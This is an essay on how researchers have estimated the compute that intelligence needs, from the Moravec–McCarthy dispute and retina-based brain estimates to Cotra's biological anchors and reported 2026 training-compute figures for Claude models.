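McCarthy (1976) disagreed in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the processing power. He also thought that "present computers well enough programmed" could reach it, and perhaps human-level vision as well. But he conceded that the shortest path might include the millionfold increase that Moravec wanted.

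McCarthy called it "simply false" that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems. He also rejected the argument that computers should copy nervous systems because animals have them, since "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution".

His best objection was that if speed was the only problem, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate a program that understood one picture, however slowly. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could apply all 1,000 operations to a single picture in 160,000 seconds, or less than two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and a newer machine, the KL-10, would need only about nine hours.

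The objection leaves out the compute needed to find such a program. AlexNet takes about 2 billion FLOP to classify a picture, or about half an hour at a million FLOP per second, although its 60 million weights would not have fitted in a PDP-10's main memory. Training AlexNet took about 6.5 × 10^17 FLOP, which would have taken 20,000 years at the same speed. A slow computer can therefore run a good vision program, but nobody could have used one to train AlexNet.

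McCarthy hoped to find programs by understanding intelligence rather than by training networks. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), he still held that the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He argued that when a computer needs a great deal of computation to match people, its designers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. For example, chess programs used thousands or even millions of times as much computation to make up for a missing mechanism.

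Later work on vision partly supports McCarthy's view, since by 2019 better methods could match AlexNet's performance with 44 times less compute. Even with that reduction, training would have taken a 1-MIPS machine more than 450 years. McCarthy would be right only if some kind of understanding could reduce the compute much further, and nobody has yet shown that such understanding exists.

*Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) explains why many researchers had agreed with McCarthy. The first computers seemed immensely powerful because they did the arithmetic of thousands of clerks. People, however, are bad at arithmetic because their billions of neurons do it awkwardly. Programs for reasoning and games later reached modest human levels on 1-MIPS machines, which made those machines look adequate. But for computer vision researchers, a single image could fill the memory and take hours to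 analyse. Researchers' estimates of the compute that intelligence needs therefore depended partly on which tasks they had tried.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec later argued that AI had missed out on decades of hardware progress. By his account, general computing power grew 100,000-fold from 1960 to 1990, while the power available to an AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. The prices in *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) show that researchers kept moving to cheaper machines.

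| Period | Price of a typical AI research machine | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | $10 million | about 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | $1 million | about 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | $100,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| Late 1980s | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990s | a few thousand dollars | 10 MIPS in 1993, over 100 in 1997 |

American defence money paid for the largest computers after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Funding then fell as early programs disappointed and the Vietnam War ended. It recovered in the 1980s, but more research groups were sharing it. Weapons laboratories kept buying new supercomputers throughout. By 1990 a 1-MIPS personal computer cost only $1,000, so researchers had no reason to buy anything cheaper, and the speed of their machines began to rise.

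Moravec blamed the stall not only on money but also on habit and a lingering belief that the early machines should have been powerful enough. People who believed this had little reason to ask for the better computers that could have tested it. Computer chess was an exception, because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. Chess programs improved from very poor play in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997.

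The 1-MIPS figure is consistent with the speed of the Sun workstation that trained LeCun's 1989 digit network, which averaged about 250,000 FLOP/s. But the figure doesn't reflect a gain for individual researchers. PDP-10 users shared their machine, and Moravec estimated in 1976 that each got about a tenth of its power, so a researcher with a 1-MIPS workstation had perhaps ten times as much as before. The number of machines also grew greatly. During these decades, cheaper computing let more people experiment but did little to increase the size of the largest experiments.

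### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec replaced his 1976 calculation with one based on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understand the retina unusually well, and robot vision programs do some of the same work. About a million nerve fibres carry its output to the brain, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

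1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec multiplied:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

The multiplication by 100,000 is the weakest step, and Moravec called it a "risky extrapolation". It assumes that brain tissue does as much useful computing per cubic centimetre as the retina does. By Moravec's figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, so scaling by neurons instead of volume would give a ratio of only 1,000 and put the brain at 1 million MIPS. The volumes are uncertain too. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. If it measured a full square centimetre, the volume ratio would be 30,000.

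The estimate also depends on how well people can program. At 100 million MIPS, each neuron gets 1,000 instructions per second, which Moravec admitted was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He assumed efficient programs could reproduce what groups of neurons do without simulating each one. Vision researchers had such programs for the retina's edge and motion detection, but nobody had them for most of the brain.

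Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain. IBM's Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent at chess to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, or one-thirtieth of his estimate. It played about as well as Garry Kasparov, the world champion, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth. But Moravec had no separate measurement of that efficiency. If he had estimated a billion MIPS for the brain, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have fit just as well.

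Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes how his estimates changed.

| Period | Operations per second needed | Basis | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | 10^12 | switching operations in the brain | about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo moon programme |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | retina, scaled up by number of neurons | a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10^14 | retina, scaled up by volume | a $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

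### Checking the forecast for the 2020s

In 1998 Moravec predicted that cheap machines powerful enough to match the brain would appear in the 2020s. He was close on raw speed, since an RTX 3090 gaming card provides 70 trillion FLOP/s for $1,300, based on the prices in Khandelwal's survey. If one FLOP counts as one instruction, that is 70 per cent of his target speed at slightly more than his target price.

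The comparison makes the forecast look more accurate than it was, because the card reaches that speed only on matrix multiplication and similar work, while Moravec was describing computers that could run any program. He also put the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, allowing one byte for each connection between neurons. The card has 24 gigabytes, about 4,000 times less.

He was less accurate about who would pay. In 1998, supercomputers costing tens of millions of dollars were within a factor of 100 of his estimate, but he thought nobody would use one to imitate a human when people were so plentiful. He expected AI to have to wait until computing power became cheap. Instead, companies such as Anthropic came to spend billions of dollars a year on compute.

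The forecast also covered only the hardware needed to run a mind. Moravec expected factories to train programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those inside the robots, and then copy the trained programs. At 10^17 operations per second, such a computer would perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in a year, equivalent to about five million AlexNet training runs but well below what the leading models of the 2020s used.

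### Budgets as censored data

Moravec and McCarthy were looking at the same failures, which could not settle their dispute. An experiment can fail because its idea needs more compute than the researcher has, or because the idea is wrong and no amount of compute would be enough. The failure alone doesn't show whether ten times as much compute would have worked.

Statisticians call data of this kind censored. If doctors end a study after five years, they know only that the surviving patients live longer than five years. If they averaged only the lifespans of those who died, they would badly underestimate how long patients live. AI researchers make a similar mistake if they estimate how much compute intelligence needs from the programs that already work, since those programs all had to run on the computers researchers had.

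Robot vision shows how the picture changes as budgets grow. Moravec listed the computing speeds that different tasks turned out to need.

| Task | Speed needed |
|---|---|
| Following a white line | 1 MIPS |
| Tracking complex grey patches | 10 MIPS |
| Following a road | 100 MIPS |
| Rough awareness of three-dimensional space | 1,000 MIPS |
| Finding three-dimensional objects in clutter | 10,000 MIPS |

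A 1-MIPS computer could run only the first of these tasks at full speed, but slow machines could do harder tasks if given more time. Moravec knew about the last task because programs had done it in an hour or so on 10-MIPS machines. McCarthy's challenge to process one picture in two days also made up for slow hardware with a longer running time. Beyond 10,000 MIPS the evidence ran out because, Moravec wrote, "research careers are too short" and computer memories too small.

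Bayes' rule shows how the same failure can lead people to different conclusions. Suppose a researcher thinks an idea is right with probability p and, if it is right, that the budget is large enough with probability s. Suppose also that a right idea with a large enough budget always succeeds. After a failure, the probability that the idea is right becomes

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

The table gives the results for a researcher who thinks the machine is almost certainly too weak (s = 1 per cent) and for one who thinks it is probably strong enough (s = 90 per cent).

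| Confidence in the idea before the failure | Afterwards, if s = 1% | Afterwards, if s = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 47% |
| 20% | 20% | 2% |

People with different beliefs about hardware could correctly draw different conclusions from the failure. Those who agreed with Moravec would learn almost nothing from it, while those who agreed with McCarthy would lose much of their confidence in the idea and look for a new one.

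Repeating the experiment on an equally weak machine doesn't help much, because it leaves the same two explanations open. If AI programs had about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, the failures of the 1980s added little evidence on this question to those of the 1960s. A failure with more compute is more informative. Suppose the researcher is 90 per cent confident in an idea and thinks the compute it needs is equally likely to fall within each of the next ten tenfold increases. After three increases without success, the researcher's confidence drops to 86 per cent, and after nine it drops to 47 per cent.

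A success is much easier to interpret than a failure. It shows that the idea works and that the task needs no more compute than the researcher used. The true requirement may be lower, because a more efficient method may exist.

### Biological anchors

The modern version of the argument concerns the compute needed to train an AI system as well as to run it. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used six biological comparisons, or anchors, to estimate the requirements for transformative AI. The blog Cold Takes describes transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". According to Epoch AI, Cotra's method treats compute as a key bottleneck.

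Three of the anchors assume a neural network that uses about as much compute as a human brain. Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10^15 FLOP/s, ten times Moravec's. Cotra then added another factor of ten, partly because current designs seemed less sophisticated than the brain, and gave the network about 3 × 10^14 weights. The formula for training is

training FLOP = F × H × K P^α.

F is the FLOP used per second of the model's experience, and P is the number of weights. K and α describe how the amount of training data grows with the size of the network. H is the "effective horizon", roughly how many seconds of experience the model needs before it gets feedback on how well it did. Feedback is almost immediate when a model predicts the next word, but might take years when it learns to plan a long project.

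Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty was the effective horizon length, H, which is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to a model improves its performance. Changing H from one second to one year multiplies the compute estimate by about 32 million. Cotra's median estimates for the neural network anchors therefore ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. Even the lower figure is equivalent to 10^15 seconds, or 32 million years, of experience at 10^16 FLOP per second.

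Of the other three anchors, the lifetime anchor starts from the computing a brain does while a person grows up. The evolution anchor uses all the computing nervous systems did while natural selection was producing humans. The genome anchor assumes the model has about as many weights as the human genome has bytes. Cotra gave 90 per cent of the probability to the six anchors and 10 per cent to the possibility that all of them were too low.

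Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, criticized this approach in 2021. According to *Moore's Law*, a wiki page that draws on Scott Alexander's account of the exchange, he argued that natural selection and laboratory researchers design things so differently that the compute one needs cannot be estimated from the compute the other needs. McCarthy had made a similar point about evolution and design in 1976. Yudkowsky also distinguished gradual improvements in algorithms from a change to a new paradigm, which could reduce the compute needed far more abruptly.

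Yudkowsky wrote his criticism as a dialogue that included an imagined reply from Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra worked. In the reply, the foundation says that its model already allows for better algorithms by assuming that the compute needed halves every two to three years, and that changing this rate makes little difference to the forecast. This answers the objection that steady progress might be somewhat faster, but not the objection about new paradigms, because nobody can estimate the size of a discovery from the rate of earlier improvements.

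*"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, from Cold Takes, offers a more modest defence. It accepts most of the specific criticisms but argues that the method can still set limits on when transformative AI will arrive. If a large enough neural network would work, a better idea could only reduce the compute needed, so a high estimate is still useful as an upper limit. But this depends on current ideas working at some scale, which McCarthy doubted when he said that even a billion times the processing power might not be enough.

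### What the models of 2026 used

Successful models are better evidence than biology of how much compute intelligence needs, as long as people know how much the models used. Most leading companies keep this secret, so outsiders estimate it from prices, hardware and other clues. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

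According to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the total includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who had put the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, revised the estimate to roughly half as much hardware. Nesov also noted that "most" still allows for the largest Claude models to have used more than 10^26. Anthropic had earlier corrected a writer quoted by Willison (2025), saying that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

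Other companies' models may have used more compute. Our World in Data reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database, about 9.4 × 10^26, and that about half of the notable models have no estimate. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). So an overestimate for Claude doesn't show that the figure for GPT-6 Astra is also too high.

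Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, because reinforcement learning improved them after pretraining. Anyone who judged their limits from pretraining alone would have underestimated them. Anthropic still regards compute as an important basis for AI research, but it has proposed lowering the regulatory threshold for large developers' models from 10^26 to 10^25 operations because the higher threshold misses some capable models.

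These figures are far below most of Cotra's. If the compute needed halves every two to three years, a requirement of 10^31 FLOP in 2020 falls to between 1.3 × 10^30 and 2.5 × 10^30 by 2026, more than 10,000 times the Claude figure. Others estimated that efficiency improved 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. At that faster rate, the requirement would fall to about 4 × 10^28 FLOP by 2026, still about 400 times the Claude figure.

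The lifetime anchor comes much closer. Cotra gave it a median of about 10^28 FLOP but only 5 per cent of the probability. At the faster rate of progress, the median falls to about 4 × 10^25 by 2026, within the range that Anthropic describes. This doesn't prove the anchor right, because people disagree about which abilities would count as transformative. If the models of 2026 already have those abilities, 10^26 operations is an upper limit on the training compute required. If they don't, the question that divided Moravec and McCarthy remains open, even with many orders of magnitude more compute than they had.
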